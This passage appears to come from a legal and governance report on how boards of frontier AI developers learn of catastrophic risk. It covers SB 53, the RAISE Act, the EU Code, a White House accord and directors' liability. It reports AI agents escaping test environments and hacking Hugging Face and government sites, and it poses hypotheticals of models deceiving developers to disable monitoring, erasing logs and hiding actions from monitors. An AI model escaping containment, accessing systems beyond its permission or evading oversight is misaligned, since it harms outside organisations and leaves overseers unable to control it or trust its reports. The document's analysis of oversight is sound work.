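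If the framework does make promises to the board, a large developer that breaks them faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which only the state's attorney general can seek. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise a company to promise its directors as little as possible in writing. The company can also withdraw a promise later if it publishes the changed framework and a justification within 30 days.

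Developers must report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. The Act recognises four kinds of incident:

- someone gains access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, or alters or steals them, and death or injury results;
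- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

Large developers must also send the office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. These summaries matter because a company may use a powerful model for months before releasing it. The Act does not require developers to give their boards the summaries or the incident reports.

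### Anonymous warnings from staff

SB 53 mentions directors only in its whistleblower protections. A large developer must give certain employees a way to report anonymously that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or that it has broken the Act's safety rules. The developer must update the employee every month on its investigation and, at least once a quarter, share the disclosures and its responses with its officers and directors, except any whom the employee accuses of wrongdoing.

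This is stronger than the settlement Boeing's shareholders obtained, under which employees' concerns go first to the chief aerospace safety officer. The Act refers to the disclosures themselves, so a manager who sent directors only a reassuring summary would struggle to show compliance. Teligent's directors, who never saw a slide about the 2016 inspection, had no such channel.

But the duty has gaps. It covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer on a product team who notices something alarming may have no right to use the channel. A quarterly deadline is slow for an emergency. The $1 million penalty applies to the Act's publication and reporting rules, but this duty is in the state's Labor Code, where enforcement depends largely on employees suing, which an employee who reported anonymously may be reluctant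 to do.

The Act also requires sharing with the directors "of the large frontier developer". In a corporate group, these could be a subsidiary's directors, so the group could satisfy the wording without informing the parent company's board, which controls the money and appoints the subsidiary's management.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 19 December 2025 and an amended version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). It takes effect on 1 January 2027. The amended text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, copies most of California's definitions and the duty to publish a framework, but differs in several ways:

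- Developers have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, counted from when they determine that one has occurred or learn enough to reasonably believe so.
- The state must agree to any schedule for internal-use summaries other than quarterly.
- The maximum penalty rises to $3 million for repeat violations.
- Large developers must file a statement naming their main owners and three people whom officials can contact.

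The Act does not mention directors, and it has no equivalent of California's rule on anonymous disclosures. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will enforce the Act and can write further reporting rules, so it could add a requirement about boards later.

Suppose that on 5 January 2027 engineers discover that a model used inside their company deceived them to switch off its own monitoring, and that this materially increases catastrophic risk. The company must report the incident to New York by 8 January and to California by 20 January. Neither state sets a date for telling the directors. If a safety employee reports the matter anonymously, California's quarterly rule would require the company to tell the directors by the end of March, more than ten weeks after the New York deadline.

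In practice a chief executive would probably call the chairman the same day. But Carillion's board also depended on its chief executive to pass on bad news, and he did not. A board can address this by setting its own deadline for reporting bad news, as Boeing's did with its 24-hour rule.

### The EU Code of Practice

European rules cover company organisation in more detail. The EU's AI Act, which is binding, requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", meaning large-scale dangers to the public. The Code of Practice describes one way to meet those duties. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*, it is voluntary, and following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance. When the Code opened for signature in summer 2025, Meta declined to sign, and Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

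That chapter, the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), divides responsibility for systemic risk into four parts. A company meets the requirement if it allocates them as follows, as far as its risks make this appropriate:

| Responsibility | Who holds it |
|---|---|
| Oversight | A committee of the "management body in its supervisory function", such as a risk or audit committee, or another suitable independent body |
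| Managing the risk | Executives who run the activities that create it, such as the head of research |
| Monitoring and support | At least one senior executive, such as a chief risk officer, who does not run research or products |
| Assurance | A head of internal audit or similar, who reports to the oversight body |

The phrase "management body in its supervisory function" covers both a German supervisory board and the non-executive directors of an English or American company. Under the Code, the executive who monitors a risk cannot be the one who profits from taking it, and the auditor reports to the people who oversee both executives. Blue Bell had no such arrangements for the risk of listeria.

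The Code still lets signatories send assurance reports to "another suitable independent body (such as a council or board)" instead of their directors, so an outside safety council could receive every report while the directors who approve the budget receive none. But the Code separately requires management bodies to oversee whether the people responsible for risk have enough staff, money, information and computing power, and directors can hardly judge that without knowing the risks.

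The Code gives signatories two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for serious harm to health, property or the environment. These reports go to the EU's AI Office and, where applicable, to national authorities. Signatories must also normally give the AI Office an updated report on the safety and security of their most capable models every six months.

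The difference from California matters for incidents that have already happened. PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign White House’s Safety Pact With No Penalties Attached* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic models broke into outside systems during testing in summer 2026, and that some of the affected organisations never noticed. Anthropic reported four such cases, and Meta also disclosed an incident, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. An intrusion that injures nobody and does not involve deceiving the developer probably falls outside California's four categories. The Code's category of serious cybersecurity breaches expressly includes cyberattacks, so it would cover a grave enough intrusion. A board that asks to hear only about incidents reportable in California could therefore miss repeated warnings like these.

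### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's name for AI. It commits each company to four layers of control:

1. internal controls that monitor models' abilities and behaviour during training and use;
2. an internal team that checks whether the controls work and that the company fixes any problems;
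3. an independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses the same controls;
4. an independent committee of the board.

Under the accord, the committee must "oversee and receive reports from" the teams that run the controls and from the internal and external auditors, and make sure that problems are fixed, as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). No other American text on catastrophic AI risk gives directors as clear a duty. The auditors' findings should reach the committee without passing through the chief executive. That would have made a difference at Star and Carillion.

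The accord is not legally binding. Trump called it "morally binding", but it has no penalties, supervising agency or government certification, according to National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord*. It also does not require companies to publish their auditors' findings, so outsiders may not learn whether a board committee acted on a bad report.

CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) sets out the dates the White House announced on 3 December. The companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the outside auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. Each company also "will aim to" have its board committee meet by 31 January to review compliance, which is weaker wording than the other two commitments use. The deadline for hiring auditors falls a month before the deadline for the standards,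 so the first auditors may have to help decide what they are checking.

The accord suggests that it may eventually make sense to write these steps into law. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), Illinois already requires safety audits, California has created a process for validating AI auditors, and Congress is considering the FRONTIER Act, which would include internal risk management and outside evaluation.

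| Rule | Is it binding? | What it requires for directors | Deadline for telling the government about an incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Yes | Anonymous staff disclosures at least once a quarter | 15 days, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger |
| RAISE Act | Yes, from 1 January 2027 | Nothing | 72 hours, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger |
| EU Code of Practice | No, but the AI Act behind it is | Oversight by a board committee or another independent body | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
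| White House accord | No | Reports from internal teams and auditors to an independent board committee | None |

### Directors of public benefit corporations

Anthropic and OpenAI's operating company are public benefit corporations, which are for-profit companies with a stated public purpose. Section 365 of Delaware's General Corporation Law requires their directors to balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the public benefit named in the charter. An ordinary Delaware board can protect outsiders if it believes that this will serve shareholders in the long run, but the board of a public benefit corporation must weigh outsiders' interests whether or not doing so serves shareholders.

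Under the statute, directors meet their duty to strike this balance if their decision is informed, free of conflicts, and one that at least some people of ordinary, sound judgment would approve. Directors cannot make an informed decision about releasing a model if they don't know how likely it is to help someone build a weapon. The company must also report to its shareholders at least every two years on how well it has promoted its public benefit, including facts measured against standards the board has chosen.

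The law does not require any particular report to the board. It also gives the people at risk no claim of their own, since naming a public benefit in the charter does not by itself create a duty to them. Only shareholders with a minimum stake can sue to enforce the directors' duty to balance competing interests.

### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI's board formed a Safety and Security Committee in May 2024 with the chief executive, Sam Altman, as a member. That September the company made it independent of management, with Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, as chair. Company leaders were to brief the committee on safety evaluations before major releases, and the committee could delay a release until they had dealt with its concerns.

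OpenAI then reorganised in October 2025, which gave the attorneys general of Delaware and California an opportunity to set conditions, because a charity controlled the company and both officials supervise charities. The operating company became a public benefit corporation. The charity, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept the power to appoint and remove its directors. The conditions on safety included the following:

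- The committee remains part of the Foundation's board and can require safety measures, including halting a release, even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it.
- Its chair sits on the Foundation's board but not on the operating company's board, whose meetings he may attend as an observer. He also receives the safety information that its directors get.
- On safety and security, the operating company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, which is to ensure that very advanced AI benefits all of humanity.

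Under the last condition, OpenAI's directors may not weigh a delay's cost to shareholders against the danger to the public, though directors of an ordinary public benefit corporation could. The attorneys general are also unusual among American officials because they have addressed what directors learn as well as what the company publishes.

The committee's power to stop a release is much greater than anything in the accord, but the committee can use that power only if managers tell it about a problem in time. Briefings before major releases would not necessarily cover a model that OpenAI uses internally, although the committee's remit covers developing models as well as releasing them. The chair's right to the other board's information is similarly limited to what managers have already given that board.

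### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are meant to have no financial interest in the company, can elect a majority of its board. The trust is also entitled to notice of certain actions that could significantly change the company. The trustees do not manage Anthropic, and the directors they elect need the same information as any other non-executive director and depend on the same managers for it.

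The company's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, has supplied some of that information. Under the October 2024 version, the chief executive and a designated responsible scaling officer decided whether a new model could go ahead without stronger safeguards. If they decided it could, they first had to share with the board and the Trust their decision, the report on the model's abilities, comments from staff and any comments from outside experts. The board also had to approve changes to the policy after consulting the Trust.

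Sharing the comments along with the decision let directors see disagreement that a summary would have hidden. However, the policy did not require their approval or set a minimum time for them to read the report. They could therefore receive a large decision just before it took effect, a danger familiar from the Trans Union case.

Anthropic has since revised the policy. SB 53 penalises a large developer for breaking its own framework, so any commitments to the board in the current version are no longer purely voluntary.

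### Google, Meta and SpaceX

Google DeepMind is part of Alphabet, a listed company whose board leaves much of its risk oversight to an audit and compliance committee. A warning from the laboratory about a model therefore has to pass through Google's management to reach Alphabet's board, which must also give its attention to advertising, antitrust cases and cloud computing. xAI is now part of SpaceX, so one board has to follow AI models, rockets and satellites.

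Meta's 2019 settlement with American officials, which included a $5 billion privacy fine, also required an independent privacy committee on its board and an outside assessor who reports directly to that committee every quarter. A court order therefore already requires a signatory to have something close to the accord's third and fourth layers.

### How twelve safety frameworks scored

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025) examined what twelve companies had promised in writing. The researchers, from SaferAI, based 65 weighted criteria on risk-management practices from industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. They scored each company on every criterion and supported the scores with quotations and reasons.

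Overall scores ranged from 34% for Anthropic to 8% for Cohere, with a median of 18%. A company that combined the best practices of all twelve would have scored 54%. The gap between the median and this combined score was widest for governance, at 20% against 75%. Governance covers decision-making, internal challenge, audit, board oversight, risk culture and transparency.

The detailed results suggest where directors would have struggled to get independent information. The median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was zero, and only Anthropic, with 75%, described a similar position in detail. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit. Most frameworks used phrases such as "may consider" for important steps like pausing development, and left unclear who had the final decision or a veto.

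The governance gap is harder to excuse than the others. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies may still be developing ways to analyse AI risks, but can copy governance from older industries. For example, they could give a risk officer a direct line to the board, as banks do.

The study assessed companies' documents, and a company may do more than it promises in them. Alphabet and Meta, for example, have board audit committees regardless of what their frameworks contain. The scores also depend on the researchers' judgment and on a standard borrowed from industries with decades of practice. A zero for internal audit means that the company has not publicly committed to having internal auditors review this risk. It may still have internal auditors.

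The study found that some companies had weakened their commitments without clear justification. SB 53 now requires large developers to publish a reason for any material change. Companies that have signed the accord since the study promise much of what the frameworks lacked, but Microsoft, Cohere and the Emirati company G42, which the study also scored, did not sign it.

The six signatories could make their promises enforceable in California by writing them into their published frameworks. But Stelling and colleagues point out that it is legally unclear what would count as a violation. A promise that the outside auditor will report to the board committee every quarter would leave much less room for argument than a promise of appropriate oversight.

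## Whether directors of an AI developer could be liable for not knowing

If a developer breaks its own safety framework, California can fine the company. Nobody yet knows whether its directors could also owe damages because they never learned how dangerous a model was. Almost all the leading developers are Delaware companies, so a claim would probably start from the Delaware oversight cases involving the ice cream maker Blue Bell, Boeing and the drug company Clovis Oncology.

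### No ruling so far

Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis (2026) wrote in May that no Delaware court had yet decided an oversight claim about AI risk, and no later ruling appears to have changed that. Shareholders have sued over AI for other reasons, but neither of the two cases below concerns a danger to the public. In 2024 a Delaware judge dismissed a claim that a telecommunications company had failed to stop its parent from pooling customer data to train AI, because the shareholder had not shown that the board was unfit to decide whether to sue (Law360, *Delaware Vice Chancellor*, 2024). On 4 December, Corso (2026), in *Ellison, Oracle Board Accused Of Hiding AI Buildout Risks*, reported a new suit accusing Oracle's directors of concealing the risks of the company's spending on data centres.

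### Why directors might be liable

The fullest argument for liability is in Stanford Law School's *The Ungovernable Machine*, an essay from March 2026. It deals with recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system changes its own code or training so that each version is better at improving the next. The essay covers companies that let such changes accumulate with little human review. Its reasoning extends to other dangerous abilities, and combined with what executives have said in public it runs as follows:

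1. **Safety is central to the business.** Blue Bell's directors had to hear about food safety because the company made essentially one product. A developer may sell ten products, but if they all run on the same self-improving system, one failure would reach all of them at once.
2. **The directors know about the danger.** Sam Altman said in 2015 that AI would probably lead to the end of the world, and Dario Amodei put the chance of a disastrous outcome at 25% in 2025, as CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech* recounts. A board can hardly plead that the idea never occurred to it.
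3. **Part of the danger is now a legal risk.** SB 53 gives the directors of large developers a law to oversee, which SolarWinds' directors mostly did not have.
4. **Some gaps in oversight are deliberate.** Managers may do without permanent logs, or let a model put its own code into use without approval, because monitoring is expensive and experts are scarce. Once nobody can reconstruct what changed, managers have nothing to report to the board.

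Directors' liability would depend mainly on the legal risk, because Delaware judges rarely hold directors liable for misjudging a business risk. The essay advises a company's general counsel to present the safety of AI systems to the board as a compliance issue, and warns that a record full of talk about efficiency would make the case look like SolarWinds.

Verdicts against a company could have a similar effect to a statute. *The Law of the Corporation as AI Law* (2026), a conference presentation, gives the example of a Los Angeles jury that found Meta and YouTube liable in March 2026 for addictive design that harmed a teenage user. The awards were small, $4.2 million and $1.8 million, but a board can't treat a finding that its product is unreasonably dangerous as an ordinary commercial matter. Meta later agreed to a $17 billion settlement with state enforcers, and on 17 November 2026 a shareholder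 sued its leaders for allegedly putting profits ahead of young users (Berg, 2026, *Meta Brass Put Pay Over Kids, Investor Says, Citing $17B Deal*).

Executives face a greater risk of liability than non-executive directors. Under the McDonald's ruling, a chief technology officer who learned that a model was erasing its logs would have to tell the board. Officers also lack the directors' protection against shareholder claims for gross negligence. But a shareholder must first show that the board could not fairly decide whether to sue, which is much harder if the directors did nothing wrong.

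The essay acknowledges that no court has yet treated the safety of AI systems as mission-critical, and that *Marchand* involved physical danger and long-established regulation. It also accepts that a breach of SB 53 would be one fact among several and would not prove bad faith. It contrasts a board whose lawyer never mentioned SB 53 with a board that heard the advice and ignored it. Both have governed badly, but only the second risks a finding of bad faith. Directors accused of not knowing would therefore have a nearly complete defence, unless they had made no real effort to be informed.

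### Why a Delaware claim would probably fail

The SolarWinds case shows that directors can avoid liability with little oversight. In the two years before the cyberattack on the company, the only board-level discussion of cybersecurity was one committee briefing, in February 2019. The company used the password "solarwinds123" until November 2019, but nobody had told the directors. Vice Chancellor Glasscock of the Delaware Court of Chancery accepted that cybersecurity was mission-critical for such a company but dismissed the shareholders' claim. He counted the briefing as an instance of oversight, and the guidance the shareholders cited from the Securities and Exchange Commission and the New York Stock Exchange did not legally require any particular protection.

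Glasscock left an opening for claims about business risk, because he thought it possible "to envision an extreme hypothetical" in which directors would be liable. *The Caremark Rule and Board Level AI Risk Management*, from Harvard's Center for Ethics, suggests that AI could provide such a case because some of its risks are so extreme. But Glasscock's hypothetical involved "bad faith actions of directors", so the directors' conduct would have to be extreme, and a very large disaster would not be enough by itself. If ten million people died because directors honestly believed a mistaken safety report, the directors would still not have acted in bad faith.

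He also doubted whether a crime by outsiders is connected closely enough to the board for its directors to be liable. If a terrorist used an AI model to make a weapon, the directors could argue, as SolarWinds' directors did, that a criminal caused the harm. That argument would be harder to make if the company's own model escaped its controls and attacked a power grid. A plaintiff would therefore prefer a case about loss of control to one about misuse, even if the damage were the same.

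Executives' public warnings are weaker evidence than they look. Shareholders argued that warnings to the whole industry should have alerted SolarWinds' board, and Glasscock answered that ignoring them may be bad practice but does not show bad faith towards a particular company. Amodei's 25% is a warning of that kind, because it concerns the future of AI in general rather than a particular model's failure on a particular test. A plaintiff needs a document about the test, and under the narrower section 220 she might see one only if it went to the board.

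A board that receives reports is even harder to sue. When Zurn dismissed the case about Boeing's door plug, she said that Delaware law does not hold directors liable "merely because a generalized risk materialized", as quoted in Mondaq's *Delaware Court Reaffirms Deference To Directors In Risk Management Cases*. Once the board committees promised in the White House accord are meeting, it would be very hard to claim that a signatory's board had no reporting system at all, even if the reports were poor.

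New laws may also help plaintiffs less than the Stanford essay suggests. On 30 October 2026 Vice Chancellor Fioravanti dismissed a claim against the directors of Illumina, a biotechnology company, who had completed an acquisition despite a European Commission order forbidding it. The Commission fined Illumina about €432 million and forced it to sell the business, but Europe's highest court later ruled that the Commission had no jurisdiction. According to A&O Shearman's *Delaware Court Of Chancery Dismisses Massey Claims Arising From Close Of Merger* (2026), Fioravanti reasoned that nobody can violate a law that does not apply to them. He also found no bad faith, because the board had taken extensive legal advice and made a business judgment under "uncertain regulatory risk".

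SB 53 contains many terms that no judge has interpreted. Suppose a model hides its actions from a monitoring tool, and the company's lawyers advise that this did not "materially" increase catastrophic risk. Directors who accept that advice in good faith and decide not to report the incident have probably met their duty, even if a court later reads the Act differently. But directors who knew the incident was reportable and agreed to hide it would face a serious risk of liability, because a board may not knowingly break the law for profit.

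The best claim would therefore rest on one of two kinds of record. In the first, as at Teligent, no committee was responsible for a legal duty central to the business, and the minutes did not mention that duty for years. In the second, the directors received a specific written warning, for example that a planned change would leave engineers unable to tell what a model had done, and approved the change without asking for any safeguard. Bongiorno and colleagues point out that AI systems often work as "black boxes", which makes them harder to monitor and their failures harder to diagnose. That could strengthen the second kind of claim, because directors who have been told that nobody can inspect a system have little basis for believing it is under control.

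A catastrophe might also remove the procedural obstacles. If it bankrupted the developer, whoever took over the company's claims could sue the directors directly, as Giuliano did for Teligent. Jenner & Block's *Delaware Court Denies Dismissal of Caremark Oversight Claims in Teligent Case* explains that the judge asked only whether it was reasonably conceivable that Giuliano could win. Giuliano would still have to prove bad faith at trial, and he could not collect more than the directors and their insurers had.

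### Negligence in England and Australia

Neither English nor Australian law requires bad faith, so directors there could be liable for careless ignorance alone. No leading developer's parent company is English or Australian, but a local subsidiary's directors would have to meet the local standard. Helleringer and Möslein, whose proposal the Stanford essay discusses, argue that directors who decide without the AI tools now available may no longer count as reasonably informed. Their argument would matter more in England and Australia than in Delaware, where an exculpation clause would cover this breach of the duty of care.

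The closest Australian case concerns Storm Financial, a financial advice company that Emmanuel and Julie Cassimatis owned and ran. Storm advised almost 90% of its clients to borrow against their homes, take out a second loan secured on their investments, and put the money into funds that track the share market. The Federal Court of Australia's *Australian Securities and Investments Commission v Cassimatis (No 8)* (2016) describes one couple, Mr and Mrs Dodson, who were 60 and 55 and together earned A$58,996 a year. On Storm's advice they mortgaged the home they had lived in for 27 years, and they paid Storm A$26,960 in fees. After the 2008 crisis they sold their investments at a loss, and neither has been able to retire.

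The case differed from earlier ones because Storm was solvent and profitable at the time of the conduct. The directors were also its only shareholders, and they had run it honestly and as the shareholders wished. ASIC nevertheless argued that they had breached their duty of care under section 180(1) by exposing Storm to the consequences of giving unsuitable advice to people at or near retirement with few assets.

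Justice Edelman agreed, holding that a reasonable director would have realised that the model was likely to produce inappropriate advice for such clients and would have taken precautions. The breaches could have led to Storm losing its financial services licence and threatened its existence. Compliance reviewers, ASIC and the non-executive directors had looked at Storm without objecting, but the couple were still liable, having designed the model and controlled the company to an extraordinary degree. ASIC did not have to prove that the company had lost money. King & Wood Mallesons' *Storm Financial* notes that ASIC never took action against Storm itself over these breaches.

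The couple lost their appeal by two judges to one, according to ASIC's *Federal Court confirms Storm Financial directors breached duties* (2020). Justice Greenwood, in the majority, said Storm's breaches of the law mattered because they carried "a foreseeable risk of serious harm to Storm's interests", as quoted in the Australian Institute of Company Directors' *The implications of the Federal Court decision on Cassimatis v ASIC*. The harms he named were the loss of Storm's licence, the threat to its existence and lawsuits by investors.

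*Cassimatis* would help a regulator suing over AI because a director can be liable for a danger she ought to have recognised, even if no disaster has followed. But Edelman proceeded on the basis that directors owe the duty only to the company, so an act that does not foreseeably harm any of the company's interests cannot breach it. The Dodsons' ruined retirement counted because it could lead to a lawsuit against the company or the loss of its licence. Edelman added that harm to the company need not be financial and that its interests include obeying the law.

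Edelman also rejected ASIC's suggestion that directors must "ensure" that the company obeys the law, because that would make them strictly liable for every breach. A year earlier, Justice Beach had said that "one expects management including the directors to take calculated risks", in a passage quoted in Corporate Law and Governance's *Australia* (2015). A foreseeable danger is not enough to make directors liable. Its likelihood, its size and the burden of avoiding it must also be considered.

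ASIC would also face a practical difficulty. *From Stepping-Stones to Throwing Stones* (Hanrahan and Bednall, 2025) states that for more than a decade ASIC sued officers for negligence only where the company's own breach of a regulatory or disclosure obligation created the risk. Without an AI safety statute for the company to break, ASIC would have to base its case on the danger alone. Non-executive directors would also point to Star, whose board escaped liability because managers had not passed on the warnings.

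### When the loss is larger than the company

All these rules assess directors' conduct mainly by the harm it could do to the company. For most risks, that is a fair guide to the total harm, because the company has to pay for the damage it causes. It is not a fair guide when the damage exceeds everything the company owns. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, compare AI with nuclear power, where American law caps what operators must pay after an accident, and point out that the cap does not reduce the danger itself. A limited company has a similar cap without any special statute, because it cannot lose more than it has.

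Suppose a developer is worth $500 billion. Each year there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that one of its models will cause a catastrophe costing $20 trillion, 40 times the company's value. A safety programme costing $3 billion a year would halve that chance. All the figures are invented.

| $ billion | Counting only the company's loss | Counting everyone's loss |
|---|---|---|
| Loss if the catastrophe happens | 500 | 20,000 |
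| Average loss per year | 0.5 | 20 |
| Average yearly saving from the programme | 0.25 | 10 |
| Yearly cost of the programme | 3 | 3 |
| Net result of buying it | 2.75 worse off | 7 better off |

A director who counted only the company's loss would reject the programme. She would be acting rationally and honestly, and she might be well informed. The other $19.5 trillion of the loss would fall on people the company could never compensate.

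For the company alone, the programme pays for itself only if the yearly chance is above 1.2%, or about 1 in 83. For everyone together, it pays for itself above 0.03%, or about 1 in 3,300. Between those two figures, the programme is worth buying for the world but not for the shareholders. Above 1.2% it is worth buying for both, and a board that had never asked for an estimate could lose a negligence case on ordinary principles, because the estimate would have justified the spending for the company's own sake.

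If the true risk is below 1.2%, the directors' ignorance may have no legal consequence. A plaintiff would have to show that the directors would have acted differently if they had known the risk, and the directors could reply that a careful board with the right figure would also have refused the programme. Real estimates of catastrophic risk are much less precise than a figure like 1 in 1,000, so both sides would have expert witnesses, and a director who chose the lower of two respectable estimates would probably not be liable.

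Investors who hold shares across the whole market might want the programme, because a $20 trillion catastrophe would also destroy much of the value of their other shares. But directors owe their duties to the company, so these other losses do not ordinarily count. A yearly chance of 1 in 1,000 is also far too distant a risk of insolvency to trigger the *Sequana* duty in English law to consider creditors' interests.

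Legislators can change the calculation by making the programme compulsory or by penalising its absence heavily enough to matter to the company. Storm's directors had to worry about their clients because the company could lose its licence. SB 53 creates no licence that a developer could lose, and its maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is 0.0002% of the value of the company in the example.

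### What public benefit status adds

If the developer were a public benefit corporation, its directors could approve the $3 billion programme openly for the sake of outsiders, and a shareholder who complained about the cost would have a weak case. The directors would also have to take the $20 trillion into account, so a board that never asked for an estimate of the risk would struggle to show that its decision was informed.

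The directors could still reject the programme, because the statute does not specify how much weight each interest gets. In the words of the presentation on corporate law as AI law, the corporate form "confers discretion without directing its exercise". The attorneys general's condition on safety decisions gives OpenAI's directors less freedom.

Public benefit status adds little to directors' risk of paying damages, because the shareholders who can sue are the ones who would have paid for the programme. Section 365 also provides that, unless the charter says otherwise, a director with no conflict of interest who fails to strike the balance has not acted disloyally or in bad faith for the purposes of an exculpation clause. Companies can also give up the status. xAI returned to the ordinary form after about a year as a Nevada public benefit corporation.

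### The San Francisco lawsuit

People outside the companies have begun to sue AI developers under other laws. On 12 November 2026 four nonprofit groups, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco Superior Court. They asked a judge to stop the five from developing or deploying new models, according to Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*.

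The nonprofit groups rely on California's unfair competition law, which covers unlawful and unfair business practices. They allege that the companies create a public nuisance by endangering public health and interfering with other people's property, such as computer systems. Their evidence includes incidents in which models escaped from test environments and attacked government websites, as reported in Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*. The complaint also quotes warnings from the companies' executives and alleges that the companies know "there is no reliable method to control their AI systems". To show that they have been harmed themselves, the groups say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the threat.

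Directors' duties would not have helped the groups, because directors owe those duties to the company and the groups are outsiders. Any money from an oversight claim would also have gone to the developers, whereas the groups want the developers to stop. A judge deciding whether something is a public nuisance looks at the harm to the public, so the gap in the worked example does not arise, and the groups do not have to prove what any board knew or frame the danger as a loss to the company.

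Much of the harm the suit describes has not happened, and a judge may be reluctant to halt an industry that legislators have so far chosen to regulate lightly. State governments are making narrower requests. Florida, which sued OpenAI in June, asked in September for an order barring the company from developing new models without outside oversight, and the motion is pending. After the filing, OpenAI said it had paused training its most capable models until they had more safeguards. In October eight more states sued, seeking financial penalties and an order barring self-improving models unless OpenAI can ensure they are aligned with human values.

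These cases could still affect directors. An order or a large settlement would turn a danger to the public into a cost for the company, as happened at Meta, and shareholders could then sue the board over it. The complaints also alert directors to specific incidents, much as the whistleblower's lawsuit did at AmerisourceBergen. A director who reads that her company's models broke into government websites, and does not ask the managers whether it is true, will find it harder to claim later that she was not told.

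## Preparing a catastrophic-risk report that a board can rely on

Neither SB 53 nor the White House accord specifies what managers must tell directors before a company trains, uses or releases a powerful model. Boards have to write that rule themselves, and OpenAI's history gives them reasons to write it carefully.

### What OpenAI's directors knew

OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive on 17 November 2023, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. He returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board. One of them, Helen Toner, said on a podcast in May 2024 that the board had learned from Twitter of ChatGPT's release in November 2022. She also said Altman had not told directors he owned OpenAI's startup fund. According to Toner, on several occasions he had given them inaccurate information about the company's few formal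 safety processes, so they could not tell how well those processes worked.

The journalist Keach Hagey, who published a biography of Altman in 2025, describes two episodes involving a safety panel that OpenAI ran with Microsoft. Altman told directors that the panel had approved three contentious features of GPT-4. Toner asked for the documents and found that the panel had approved only one. Microsoft also tested GPT-4 in India without the panel's approval. Directors heard about this from an employee in a corridor, after a six-hour board meeting at which nobody had mentioned it.

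The law firm WilmerHale later reviewed the dismissal, and OpenAI published a summary of the review in March 2024. The lawyers found that a breakdown of trust had caused the dismissal, not concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. They also found that Altman's conduct had not made it necessary. These findings concern why the directors acted, so they do not contradict Toner's account of what the directors had been unable to find out.

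Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist and another of the four directors, had written a 52-page memo for the independent directors accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". Most of the material came from Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer. Testifying in October 2025 in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company, Sutskever said he had since learned the importance of first-hand knowledge. The directors therefore had conflicting accounts from senior executives and nobody whose job was to check them. Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, thinks it is hard to tell whether an internal audit team would have changed the outcome.

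In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's AI agents broke out of a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models (Athrappully, 2026). OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" on 26 August. California sued the company in November and cited the breakout as one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Neither OpenAI nor the outside researchers who investigated appear to have said publicly when the directors learned of it or from whom, so the directors may have heard within hours or only after several weeks. A board can enforce a deadline like Boeing's 24-hour rule only if managers record when they first learned of an incident and when they told the directors.

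### Which decisions need a report

A board should receive a report before the company starts a large training run, before staff begin using the new model internally, and before release.

Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* that developers should do most risk-management work before the final training run. Some safeguards, such as protecting a model's weights from theft, take a long time to build, and a team that starts early is under less pressure from a release date. Developers can also use the computing power they plan to use for training to forecast roughly how capable a model will be. The first report therefore consists mainly of forecasts and a plan, which later reports compare with test results.

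Companies can easily overlook the risks of using their models internally. The risk process in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers released models, but only "in some cases" models used internally, where the concern is that a model might get around oversight. The Hugging Face intrusion began in a test environment, so a report prepared only for release could have come too late. Directors should have a report on internal use before staff connect a model to the company's code or the internet.

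Managers should also update a report when circumstances change. New tools can make a finished model more capable without further training, and an incident may show that a safeguard is weaker than the tests suggested.

### Setting limits before the results arrive

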